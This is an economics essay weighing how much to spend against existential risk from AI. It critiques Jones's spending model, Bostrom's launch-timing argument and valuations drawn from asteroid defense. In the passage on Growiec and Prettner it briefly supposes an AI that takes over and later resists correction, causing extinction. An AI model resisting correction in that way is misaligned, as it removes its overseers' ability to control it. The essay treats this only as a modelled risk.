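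Multiplying by ten years, however, is a mistake in units. Someone who gives up 10 percent of their consumption for ten years loses a full year's worth. Jones's equation includes the safety gained from all ten years of spending but only one year of the cost, because it measures the value of life in single years of consumption and income in ten-year blocks.

Giving up 15.8 percent of $56,000 a year for ten years costs each person about $88,000, which is far too much for the resulting reduction in risk. The risk falls from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, a reduction worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. Jones's opening calculation valued removing the entire risk at $100,000.

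Counting all ten years of cost reduces the 4.23 in the equation to 0.42. The first dollar then buys 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend at baseline is zero. It is also zero in every other row of the table except the last, which counts one future generation. There, the best amount falls from 29.5 percent of GDP a year to about 5 percent.

The mistake appears in the March 2025 draft, and Jones presented the same results in August. The published version, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), places the danger in the next "decade or two" instead of the next decade. It still concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered.

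With a ten-year period, the mistake has the same effect as multiplying the risk by ten. So 15.8 percent is the right answer for someone who puts the risk at 10 percent, and 8.3 percent is right for a risk of 5 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. However, none of the questions was about the next ten years.

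### What the simulations add

Because his inputs are uncertain, Jones ran the model 10 million times, drawing each input at random from a range in which every value was equally likely. The risk without spending ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the removable share from 0 to 100 percent, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate ranged from 0 to 99 percent, and the time until the danger came ranged from 5 to 20 years.

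The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year across the runs. It was zero in 33 percent of them and at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent, so when any spending was worthwhile, a large amount almost always was.

Running the model many times makes the average precise but adds no evidence about AI. In 33 percent of the combinations Jones assumed, spending does too little good to be worthwhile, so the best amount is zero. That share would change if he assumed other ranges. When he raised the upper limit for the risk from 2 to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP and the share of combinations with zero spending fell to 13 percent.

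The range for effectiveness is the hardest to defend. Jones treats every value from 0 to 99 percent as equally likely, which assumes that spending a year's GDP would probably remove a large part of the removable risk. It removes less than a tenth in only about one run in ten. Someone who suspects that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI safe at any price would put much more weight on low values. The draws are also independent, so high risks are no more likely than low ones to be hard to reduce.

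Counting the full cost changes the simulations as much as it changes the baseline. With Jones's ranges, the best amount to spend would then be zero in about 85 percent of the runs.

### What the money would buy

The corrected model recommends spending nothing at baseline because Jones assumes that safety is very expensive, so the result doesn't show that spending on AI safety is wasteful. American GDP is about $31 trillion, so in his baseline the first $100 billion would lower the risk by only about 1 in 89,000. That would prevent about 3,800 expected deaths among 340 million Americans, worth $38 billion.

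A $100 billion program would have to prevent 10,000 expected deaths to be worth the money, which means lowering the risk by 1 in 34,000. If the risk is 1 percent, the program would have to remove about a third of a percent of it. Many people who work on AI safety would probably expect a well-run program of that size to achieve more. Jones told an audience in August 2025 that spending $100 billion, a third of 1 percent of GDP, was "straightforward to justify." He may be right, but the case depends on what the program would do.

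There is almost no evidence on how effectively spending reduces the risk, and Jones chose his baseline for effectiveness without data. At the recommended 15.8 percent of GDP, that baseline implies that a 1 percent increase in spending lowers the risk by 0.275 percent. This is more than 27 times the elasticity of 0.01 that he had used as a rough guess to get 1.8 percent.

The curve also assumes that each additional dollar removes the same share of the remaining removable risk. In practice, a few cheap precautions might remove much of it. Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion for AI safety would need to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by 1 in 65,000 to be worthwhile. Jones's baseline curve implies that the same spending would lower the risk of extinction by only about 1 in 900,000. Neither figure is based on observed effects of safety spending.

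It isn't clear what counts as safety spending. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, the economist Danial Lashkari points out that the costs of fighting COVID-19 were well defined, whereas it is less clear what an investment against AI risk would be. Most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops, so he doubts that decisions about safety spending can be separated from decisions about AI development. Joshua Gans goes further in *i think we will be ok*, arguing that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its improvement dramatically.

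If Gans is right, people give up more for safety by waiting longer for better AI than by funding research. Jones leaves the loss from waiting out of his model because he treats income as fixed and assumes that AI development will go ahead. Technical research might still find ways to make AI safer with less delay, and its value would then include the benefits of getting better AI sooner.

### A planner who would pay more

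Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach even larger figures by instead calculating what share of consumption a planner who wants the best future for humanity would give up every year, forever, to remove the risk from AI completely. They do not model how spending reduces the risk, so their figures are willingness to pay for certainty, not recommended budgets.

The AI in their model can do every economically valuable task better than people and takes over the important decisions. In their low-risk case, there is a 1 percent chance that its goals are wrong from the start and everyone dies at once. If that doesn't happen, there is another 1 percent chance that it later resists correction and causes extinction after 50 years. If all goes well, consumption grows by 5 to 40 percent a year.

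The planner would give up at least 12 percent of consumption every year to avoid these two risks. The figure is 25 percent with growth of 30 percent and a discount rate of 3 percent, and 98 percent with the fastest growth and the lowest discount rate. These figures are much higher than a selfish person's would be because the planner counts an endless future, in which people would be far richer.

Growiec and Prettner use logarithmic utility for these results, so extra consumption always adds something worthwhile. They consider this a cautious assumption. If utility has a ceiling, as in Jones's model, the planner would give up almost all consumption to avoid extinction, or would prefer not to build such an AI at all, because great wealth then adds little and losing most of it matters less than surviving.

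The result depends partly on how the model measures the value of being alive. Its figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum needed to survive. If the ratio were 50, the lowest spending estimate would fall from 12 percent of consumption to about 5 percent.

Growiec and Prettner say the low-risk case matches the views of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks extinction is very unlikely. But the 1 percent risks apply only after an AI takeover. To illustrate LeCun's views, they assume a 50 percent chance that AI powerful enough to take over arrives and then a 1 percent chance that it does take over, which makes the overall risk of doom about 1 in 10,000.

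If there is only a 0.5 percent chance that the planner faces the two risks, the share of consumption falls from 25 percent to about 0.14 percent, which is still roughly $27 billion a year in the United States. Even an optimist could therefore value complete safety at far more than anyone spends on it, although the value of partial safety again depends on how much of the risk the money removes.

### Current spending and the policy debate

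Figures for actual spending are old and rough. Growiec and Prettner use a figure of about $50 million worldwide for 2020, the top of Ord's range, and an estimate that about 400 people worked on AI alignment in 2022. They also cite a 2024 estimate that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety. The number of safety researchers has certainly grown since then, but so has the rest of the industry. In *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones, Chevalier (2025) writes that the United States was reducing its spending on AI risk in its 2026 budgets.

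Jones's minimum of 1 percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, over 6,000 times the 2020 estimate. Lashkari put all AI investment in 2025 at about the same share of GDP, so meeting the minimum would have required the country to spend about as much on making AI safe as on building it. He put American spending to limit climate change at 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP.

Jones told Dave Gilson (2026), a writer for Stanford's magazine, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was, but it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now." That claim is more modest than the figure of 8 percent of GDP, and the mistake in the model does not refute it. If current spending is in the hundreds of millions of dollars, it could be far too low even if 1 percent of GDP is far too high.

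The larger percentages have nevertheless entered the policy debate. In May 2026 Andrew Leigh, an economist and assistant minister in the Australian government, cited Jones in the Giblin Lecture at the University of Tasmania. According to the Australian Treasury's text, *The economics of human extinction* (2026), he said that Jones's model can justify spending 1 percent of GDP a year without giving any value to future generations, and that the "baseline selfish calibration" gives more than 8 percent. The figure of more than 8 percent is the average of the simulations, while the baseline values give 15.8 percent. Leigh also cited Growiec and Prettner as evidence that even a small chance of catastrophe can justify substantial investment in safety.

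*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, an online post by Impatient_Longtermist (2025), uses Jones's results to claim that spending is more than a thousand times too low. That claim requires estimates of both current spending and the right amount, and the model doesn't provide a reliable estimate of the right amount.

Leigh's explanation for low spending doesn't depend on the model. A government that funds AI safety bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with people in every other country, so each government has a reason to wait for the others. People not yet born would also benefit, but they cannot vote or pay. Companies profit from more capable AI, but much of the benefit of their safety work goes to rivals and the public.

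Jones sees the same problem among AI companies. Each may keep racing because it thinks that the danger will arrive whether or not it slows down, and that it is more careful than its competitors. He suggests taxing the specialized chips that AI runs on and spending the revenue on safety research. The tax would also make computing more expensive, so it might reduce the risk partly by slowing AI down.

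## When the same technology might also lengthen lives

Jones's spending model assumes that AI will be developed and counts only the deaths AI might cause. But an AI powerful enough to transform the economy might also find cures for cancer and heart disease. Anyone deciding whether to build it would then have to weigh the added risk of dying from AI against the reduced risk of dying from other causes.

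*The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) calculates the largest risk of human extinction that a planner should accept in exchange for faster growth in consumption from AI. The planner adds up everyone's utility, including that of people not yet born. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year. With AI, it grows by 10 percent a year, but there is a one-time chance that AI kills everyone at the start.

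### A worked case

Let today's consumption be 1, and let a year of life with consumption c have a utility of 7 − 1/c. A year of life is then worth six years of consumption, which Jones derives from a VSL of $10 million. Utility can never rise above 7, however rich people become. The planner discounts the future by 1 percent a year after allowing for births. If the annual death rate is m and consumption grows at rate g, total utility is proportional to:

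7 / (0.01 + m) − 1 / (0.01 + m + g)

Jones assumes a death rate of 1 percent a year, which means a life expectancy of 100 years. The total is 325 without AI and 341.7 with it. The planner should build the AI if 341.7 times the probability that it does not kill everyone is more than 325, which means the risk must be below 4.9 percent.

The limit is low because people are already fairly close to the ceiling on utility, and ordinary growth would bring them closer anyway. Even unlimited consumption from the first day would raise the total only to 350 and the acceptable risk to 7.1 percent.

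If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average, the total rises to 458 and the planner should accept a risk of up to 29 percent. By the same formula, halving the death rate without any extra growth would justify a risk of 26 percent. Extra consumption loses value as people get richer, but extra years of life do not. Jones describes longer lives as "in the same units" as extinction risk.

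The table gives Jones's limits for different assumptions about how quickly extra consumption loses value.

| Fall in the value of an extra dollar when consumption rises by 1 percent | Growth of 10 percent | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10 percent and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 percent | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 percent (the worked case) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 percent | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

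If the fall is exactly 1 percent, utility has no upper bound, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for unlimited consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers the lower rows.

In this model, giving the future more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI also reduces mortality. With unlimited consumption and no medical gains, a much lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation would live longer and the world would have more people at any one time. The planner counts each additional person as a gain, so someone who doesn't think a larger population is better has no reason to accept the 91 percent figure.

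### A planner who accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner leave the medical benefits out of their main calculation and reach a far lower limit on the acceptable risk of extinction. In their preferred case, AI raises growth to 30 percent, the discount rate is 3 percent, and the value of an extra dollar falls by 1.5 percent when consumption rises by 1 percent. Their planner would build the AI only if the risk of immediate extinction were below 0.28 percent. If the value of an extra dollar fell by 1 percent instead, the limit would be 45 percent.

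The 0.28 percent comes mostly from the high value of a year of life in their model. People in the model are so far above the minimum they need to survive that their utility is almost at its ceiling, which makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, that is $17 million, more than US agencies use for a whole statistical life. If a year of life were worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's model, and everything else stayed the same, the limit would be about 16 percent.

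Growiec and Prettner accept that an AI that lowered other risks would be more attractive, but argue that humanity would probably survive for hundreds of thousands of years if it faced only natural dangers, so AI has little extinction risk to remove. That doesn't answer Jones, whose gains come from preventing ordinary deaths. In Growiec and Prettner's model, welfare depends on the utility of a typical person at each date, so it makes no difference whether the people alive in 2080 are the same people as today or their grandchildren, although this matters a great deal to someone with cancer.

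### Where 97 percent comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has often argued for preventing extinction for the sake of future generations. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), however, counts only people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would end aging and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. At that rate, about 0.07 percent a year, life expectancy would be 1,400 years.

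If superintelligence might instead kill everyone immediately, launching it raises life expectancy as long as:

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97 percent. Money does not appear in the calculation at all, and neither does the VSL.

The limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years and on counting each year equally. The table applies Bostrom's method to two life expectancies. The 60-year figure comes from his example of a world where AI improves medicine but doesn't stop aging. For the diminishing value of extra years, the table uses his middle estimate from health research, in which doubling someone's remaining life makes it 1.67 times as valuable.

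| How future years count | 1,400 years after success | 60 years after success |
|---|---|---|
| All equally | 97% | 33% |
| Extra years lose value | 93% | 26% |
| Discounted by 3 percent a year | 44% | 15% |
| Both | 35% | 11% |

Discounting makes the most difference in the first column because most of the extra years are centuries away. At 3 percent a year, a 1,400-year life expectancy is worth 33 years today, and a 40-year life expectancy is worth 18. Bostrom also considers the possibility that life after success might be better, not just longer. If each year were twice as good, the 44 percent would rise to 72 percent.

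His estimate for the diminishing value of years may make the gamble look too attractive. It implies that someone would accept a 40 percent chance of dying immediately to double their remaining life. For someone who would accept only a 10 percent chance, the value of added years levels off much faster. With a life expectancy of 1,400 years at stake, the highest risk that person would accept is 42 percent without discounting and about 8 percent with it. Nobody has experience of choosing between decades and centuries, so survey answers are weak evidence for either estimate.

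### What happens if development waits

The 97 percent also assumes that people must launch superintelligence now or never. If researchers can make it safer in the meantime, a risk well below 97 percent may still be a reason to wait. Bostrom gives a formula for the delay that maximizes life expectancy:

delay = (1 / r) × ln(p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁))

Here p is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The annual death rate is m₀ before superintelligence and m₁ after it. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 9.4 years, by which time the risk is 19 percent. After that, another year of safety work would remove slightly less risk than people would face from ordinary causes of death during that year.

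So with safety improving at that speed, launching at a risk above 19 percent would not maximize life expectancy, although every risk up to 97 percent passes the simple test. But if the risk fell by only a hundredth each year, then under the formula it would be better to launch immediately at a risk of 50 percent, because too many people would die during the wait.

Bostrom's later models allow safety work to speed up once researchers can test a finished system. In these models, the best choice is often to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it. This result depends on his assumption that the most useful safety work comes at that stage, and on someone being able to enforce the pause. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added the option of pausing to Jones's model. After a correction to the code in August 2025,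 pausing was the best choice in some cases.

Medicine may also improve without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that an effective treatment for aging would make a longer delay worthwhile, since more people would live to see the launch. Jones gets the 29 percent limit by assuming that the death rate never falls without AI. If ordinary medicine would halve it in 20 years, the same calculation gives a limit of about 12 percent.

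### Choosing a gamble and imposing one

Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, so refusing the operation isn't safe either. He writes in his summary that even high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting." But he warns that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. It leaves out future generations and assumes that one person can set the launch date. Attempts to delay the launch could also backfire, for example by moving the work to secret military programs. The 97 percent is the break-even point for average life expectancy under his assumptions, and he doesn't conclude that governments should allow such a risk.

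The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls Bostrom's decision to set future generations aside "a kind of deniability clause." He worries that policymakers will remember the conclusion and forget the assumptions. He also doubts that the model represents what living people want, since many of them care about what happens after they die. He thinks most people would be appalled if asked to accept even a 1 percent chance of extinction in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Häggström is guessing, but Bostrom has no survey of this choice either.

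Häggström's other objection is about consent, and it would hold even if the model described everyone's preferences correctly. A patient who chooses surgery risks only their own life, whereas launching superintelligence would expose everyone to the same risk, including people who would refuse it. Häggström wants the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban.

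People would disagree even if they all believed the same forecasts. Suppose AI had a 50 percent chance of killing everyone and would otherwise add 20 years to everyone's life. The life expectancy of an old person with 5 years left would rise to 12.5 years, while that of a young person with 60 years left would fall to 40. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want an early launch. He thinks that giving priority to people who are worse off would therefore favor a shorter delay.

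Whether someone would accept a risk of extinction for higher consumption also depends on their income. Suppose an AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent for each 2 percent chance of extinction. In Jones's model, it is worth using for someone who values a year of life at less than five times their annual consumption. With the utility function in the worked case, a person with average consumption values a year of life at 6 times their annual consumption, so they would refuse the gamble. A person with half as much consumption values it at 2.5 times their own and would accept.

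An average limit for the whole population hides these differences, and for a risk this large there may be no sum big enough to compensate the people who lose. A majority vote would give the decision more legitimacy than leaving it to a company. But it would still let the majority risk the lives of everyone else, and young children, who may have the most years to lose, could not vote.

There may also be no vote. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to decide, and suspect that such people are unusually willing to risk extinction. In slides from July 2025, Jones likewise wondered whether entrepreneurs are "not very risk averse." If entrepreneurs belong in the top row of his table and most other people in the second, entrepreneurs would accept seven times as high a risk of extinction for the same economic growth.

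## Whether the deaths of everyone can be added up one by one

Shulman and Thornley, like Jones, value the danger from AI by adding up what each person would pay to reduce their own risk of death. Chevalier points out that this assumes the loss of everyone at once equals the sum of the separate losses.

Suppose a country of 340 million people faces one of two dangers. The first is a disease that is certain to kill 1 percent of them, but nobody knows whom. The second is a 1 percent chance that an accident will kill everyone. Either way, the expected number of deaths is 3.4 million, and each person has a 1 percent chance of dying. People who care only about their own survival would pay the same to escape either danger, so the two count as equally bad in a calculation based on their VSL.

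But the disease would leave more than 336 million people to grieve, raise children and keep the country going. The accident would probably never happen, but if it did, nobody would be left. Adding up what people would pay for their own safety leaves out these differences.

### Fairness and catastrophe aversion

Someone who is catastrophe averse prefers a likely loss of a few lives to an unlikely loss of many, even when the expected number of deaths is the same. They consider 100 deaths in one event more than 100 times as bad as one death.

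*Equity and Public Risk* (Keeney 1980) showed that a concern for fairness can lead to the opposite preference. Suppose one of two workers will certainly die and the other is safe. It seems fairer to give each an independent 50 percent risk. The expected number of deaths is still one, but there is a 25 percent chance that neither dies and a 25 percent chance that both do. A planner who judges outcomes by the number of deaths alone can prefer this arrangement only if the second death counts for less than the first.

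The algebra is short. Let L(1) and L(2) be the badness of one death and two deaths, and let p and q be the two workers' risks. The expected loss is:

(p + q) × L(1) + p × q × (L(2) − 2 × L(1))

Suppose two people face independent risks of death, p and q, and L(n) is the loss a planner assigns to n deaths. Making the risks more equal without changing their sum raises p × q, the chance that both people die. This lowers the expected loss only if L(2) is less than twice L(1). A planner who always prefers more equal risks must therefore also prefer a 1 percent chance that everyone dies to the certain death of 1 percent of people.

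People who care about fairness don't have to accept that conclusion, and few would. If the workers drew lots, each would have a 50 percent risk and exactly one would die. Keeney's planner, who looks only at the number of deaths, cannot distinguish this lottery from choosing the victim in advance. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, which Keeney wrote with Robert Winkler in 1985, therefore separates the fairness of the risks people face beforehand from the fairness of who dies. The disease and the accident are equally fair beforehand. The accident is fairer afterwards only in the sense that everyone dies, and that is a poor reason to prefer it.

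Surveys don't show clearly whether people consider deaths in one disaster worse than the same number of separate deaths. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982) reports that people were asked to compare the certain death of one unidentified person in a population with a small independent risk for everyone, with one expected death in each case. Most people's answers showed catastrophe aversion. But in the London Underground survey, two thirds of people denied that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident are worse than the same number in separate accidents. The dangers in the 1982 comparison were also tiny. In a large population, the independent risks would have a 37 percent chance of killing nobody and a 26 percent chance of killing two or more people, so the answers are little evidence of how people view extinction.

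One argument for simply counting expected deaths is that a government makes thousands of safety decisions, and this rule saves the most lives across all of them. The argument is weaker for extinction, which can happen only once and leaves no later decisions to offset the loss.

### What asteroid defense implies

Chevalier looks for evidence in what the United States spends on protection from asteroids, which could also kill everyone. In 2022, NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its path. She estimates what this program implies about the value of an American life:

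- An asteroid that might end civilization arrives about once in 700,000 years. A smaller "city-killer" arrives about once in 20,000 years and has a 2 percent chance of hitting the United States. Together, the annual risk is 2.4 in a million.
- If the program halves this risk, it removes 12 in a million over ten years.
- Among 340 million Americans, that prevents about 4,100 expected deaths.
- The program cost at most $3 billion, or roughly $0.75 million per death.

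Chevalier's figure is a tenth of the $7.5 million that she takes as Jones's benchmark. Gans, who attended the conference where economists discussed both figures, reported that hers suggested a life was worth "more like $750,000."

The calculation is too rough to support that reading. It assumes that a city-killer would kill every American if it hit the United States. If we ignore the smaller asteroids, whose victims would add little to the total, the cost per death rises to about $1.2 million. Chevalier describes the assumption that the program would halve the risk as a guess. If the program removed only 8 percent of the risk from large asteroids, rather than half, the cost per death would match Jones's benchmark. But the calculation leaves out everyone outside the United States. Counting all 8 billion people would lower the $1.2 million to about $50,000.

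A low cost per death prevented may also mean the program was a bargain. Someone who pays $20 for a smoke alarm may value their life at far more than the alarm's price implies. Chevalier's method works only if the government could have bought more protection at the same price and chose not to. She acknowledges that if further protection would have cost more, the implied value of a life would be higher.

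She suggests three reasons for the low spending. People may really think extinction is less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. They may be unable to judge very small probabilities. Or each country may be waiting for others to pay.

A 2023 Pew Research Center poll is some evidence against the first explanation. Only 9 percent of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defense, while 60 percent thought it should be the agency's highest priority. But respondents didn't have to pay anything to say so, and their answers don't show how much they would pay.

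The history of the budget is better evidence that spending doesn't measure what people value. In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find at least 90 percent of asteroids 140 meters or wider by 2020, but at first provided little money. According to an article Chevalier cites, NASA's budget for planetary defense then grew by more than 4,000 percent in ten years. The value Americans place on their lives surely didn't rise that much. Wage studies at least start from choices workers make about their own risk, whereas an agency's budget depends on lobbying, competing projects and which officials take an interest.

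### Waiting for other countries to pay

A country that pays to deflect an asteroid protects every other country for free. Suppose 20 countries of equal size would each gain $1 billion from a precaution that costs $5 billion. Together they would gain four times the cost, but no country would buy it alone. Economists call leaving the cost to other countries free-riding.

Free-riding helps explain why most countries spend almost nothing on asteroids. It is a weaker explanation for the American shortfall, because Chevalier counts only American lives and the program still looks cheap. The European Union spends about half as much per person as the United States, but its VSL is also about half as high, so its spending falls short by a similar proportion.

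Chevalier expects free-riding to be a bigger problem with AI than it was in the pandemic. During the pandemic, people who stayed home mainly protected themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. Research that prevents an AI catastrophe would protect every country. A country that slows AI development also gives up income that rivals can take. Poorer countries, where an extra dollar matters more, might speed up their own work and undo the reduction in risk.

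Governments can cooperate. A European spacecraft, for example, is on its way to study the asteroid that NASA hit. But if free-riding keeps spending low, the reason would be that countries have no good way to buy survival together, and the low spending would not show that people value survival less than the sum suggests.

### Several catastrophes at once

Cost-benefit analysis usually tests one project at a time. This works for guard rails because paying for one hardly changes what a country can afford. Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed that it can fail for catastrophes, because preventing all of them may not be worth the cost even if preventing each one alone would be.

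In the worked example on large risks, a person would give up 64 percent of a year's consumption to remove a 1 percent risk of death, but only 78 percent to remove two such risks. If each precaution costs 45 percent, either is worth buying alone, but the two together cost 90 percent, which is more than the person would give up for both, so the person should buy only one. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* (Pindyck and Martin, 2017) likewise suggests that preventing a major pandemic might crowd out a policy to prevent extreme climate change.

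One danger can also make it more valuable to prevent another, because economic disasters would leave people poorer and further losses hurt poor people more. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2020) estimate both effects for pandemics and economic collapses. They assume that a pandemic strikes about once in 50 years and kills an average of 4 percent of the population, and they set the VSL at seven times lifetime consumption. In their model, a death is as bad as a very large, permanent fall in the victim's consumption. In an earlier version, Martin and Pindyck (2019) calculate that killing 5 percent of people would be as bad as cutting everyone's consumption by 21 to 26 percent.

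| Danger removed | Share of consumption people would give up every year |
|---|---|
| Pandemics, if there were no economic disasters | about 6% |
| Pandemics | about 10% |
| Economic disasters | about 23% |
| Both | about 29% |

The threat of economic disasters accounts for about 40 percent of what people would pay to prevent pandemics. But people would pay less to remove both dangers together than the 33 percent total for removing each one separately. If pandemics were twice as frequent and economic shocks followed a more severe pattern, people would give up 18 percent of consumption to prevent pandemics.

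These are the maximum amounts people would pay, not recommended budgets, and Martin and Pindyck expect most of the pandemic risk could be removed for much less. Whether the interaction matters for AI depends on the size of the program. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $1,200 per American over ten years, too little to affect the value of other precautions much. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year, the amount recommended in Jones's baseline, would affect the value of nearly everything else a government does.

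Martin and Pindyck count a pandemic's victims one by one, so they don't test whether many deaths together are worse than the sum of the individual deaths. But they warn that adding up VSLs overstates what society would pay when many lives are at stake. At the usual VSL, the American population is worth about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of 40 years of GDP.

Nobody could pay that sum, but a small chance of the loss would be valued at only a fraction of it. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing the whole population would be valued at $300 billion, or about 1 percent of current American GDP.

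### When the expected loss has no limit

In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that some dangers are so open-ended that the expected loss may have no limit. Suppose each step up in severity makes a disaster ten times as bad but a hundred times less likely. Each step adds a tenth as much to the expected loss as the one before, so the total approaches a finite limit. If each step instead makes the disaster only half as likely, it adds five times as much as the one before, and the total grows without limit.

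A distribution has a fat tail when the probability of extreme outcomes falls this slowly. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that fat tails are hard to avoid when data are scarce. Even if outcomes follow a bell curve, analysts must estimate its width from few observations, and allowing for error in that estimate greatly raises the calculated probability of extreme outcomes. In his model, the harm from extreme losses grows faster than their probability shrinks.

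Weitzman called the result the dismal theorem. To keep the loss finite, he had to set a value on the survival of civilization, and he modeled that value on the VSL. According to the theorem, the amount people should give up today for one certain extra unit of future consumption rises without limit as that value rises.

His utility function has the same shape as the one in the earlier worked example. If civilization is worth v years of consumption per person, the share of consumption people would give up to remove a risk p of losing it is:

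v × p / (1 + v × p)

| Value of civilization, in years of consumption per person | Payment to remove a risk of 1 in 200 | Payment to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 9% |

The top row is roughly an ordinary VSL, so using it amounts to adding up the deaths one by one. Weitzman thinks the value of civilization is probably much higher, but he has no way to measure it.

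William Nordhaus, a pioneer of climate economics, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) gives the example of an asteroid that society could deflect for $10 trillion. If losing all consumption is infinitely bad, society should pay that sum however unlikely the impact is, even if the chance is one in a number with a million zeros. Nordhaus considers this unrealistic and would treat such a loss as extremely but finitely bad, just as analysts put a finite value on a statistical death.

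He also argues that the expected loss is unlimited only if the tail is very fat, meaning that disasters become rarer only slowly as they get worse. He measured this rate for economic disasters using data from 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. At the rate he found, the expected loss would be unlimited only if people were more averse to risk than economists normally observe. This evidence is reassuring about ordinary disasters but not about extinction, because every country in the data survived.

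Nordhaus's other point is more useful for policy. Even if the worst outcomes dominate the expected loss, they don't affect the choice between policies that cannot prevent them.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, agrees that setting a limit on the loss easily removes the infinity. But the answer then depends on the limit, as the table shows. For a risk of 1 in 100,000, raising the value of civilization from 100 to 10,000 years of consumption raises the payment about ninetyfold.

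The AI estimates that count only people alive now give a finite expected loss, because the number of people is finite, each has a finite VSL, and the probability cannot exceed 100 percent. The expected loss can become infinite only if analysts also count an unlimited future or set no limit on the value of civilization.

### When nobody knows the probability

Astronomers can estimate the chance of a large asteroid impact from orbits and past collisions, but nobody has comparable records for an AI catastrophe. Chevalier asks how the public could judge whether the government is spending enough when the probability is a matter of opinion.

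The usual approach is to average the possible probabilities, weighted by how plausible each seems. Suppose someone is 99 percent confident in the skeptics' estimate of 0.12 percent from the 2023 discussions, but thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the worried group's estimate of 20 percent is right. Their average is about 0.32 percent, nearly triple the skeptics' estimate, and the value of removing the risk rises in proportion.

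This gives extreme estimates a great deal of influence. Weitzman objects to ignoring them because that amounts to setting small, imprecise probabilities "precisely to 0," which is also a guess and probably a worse one. But he also warns economists against giving policymakers crisp answers that depend on arbitrary assumptions. He recommends that they do the best cost-benefit analysis they can and show how the result changes with the assumptions.

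The main defense of a rough calculation is that a government that refuses to make one still has to choose a budget. Dividing that budget by the number of deaths it is expected to prevent, as Chevalier did, gives a value per death prevented that officials may never have considered or defended. An explicit calculation can be badly wrong, but other people can find its mistakes, such as assuming that a "city-killer" would kill everyone in a country.

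Some decisions don't require anyone to settle how bad extinction is. By Shulman and Thornley's method, spending $10 billion on AI safety is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 1 in 65,000. If losing everyone is only a tenth as bad as the sum of the deaths, the reduction has to be at least 1 in 6,500. If losing everyone is ten times as bad as the sum, 1 in 650,000 is enough. Someone who expects a reduction of 1 in 5,000 can support the spending in all three cases, but someone who expects 1 in 30,000 has to decide whether the deaths can be added up.
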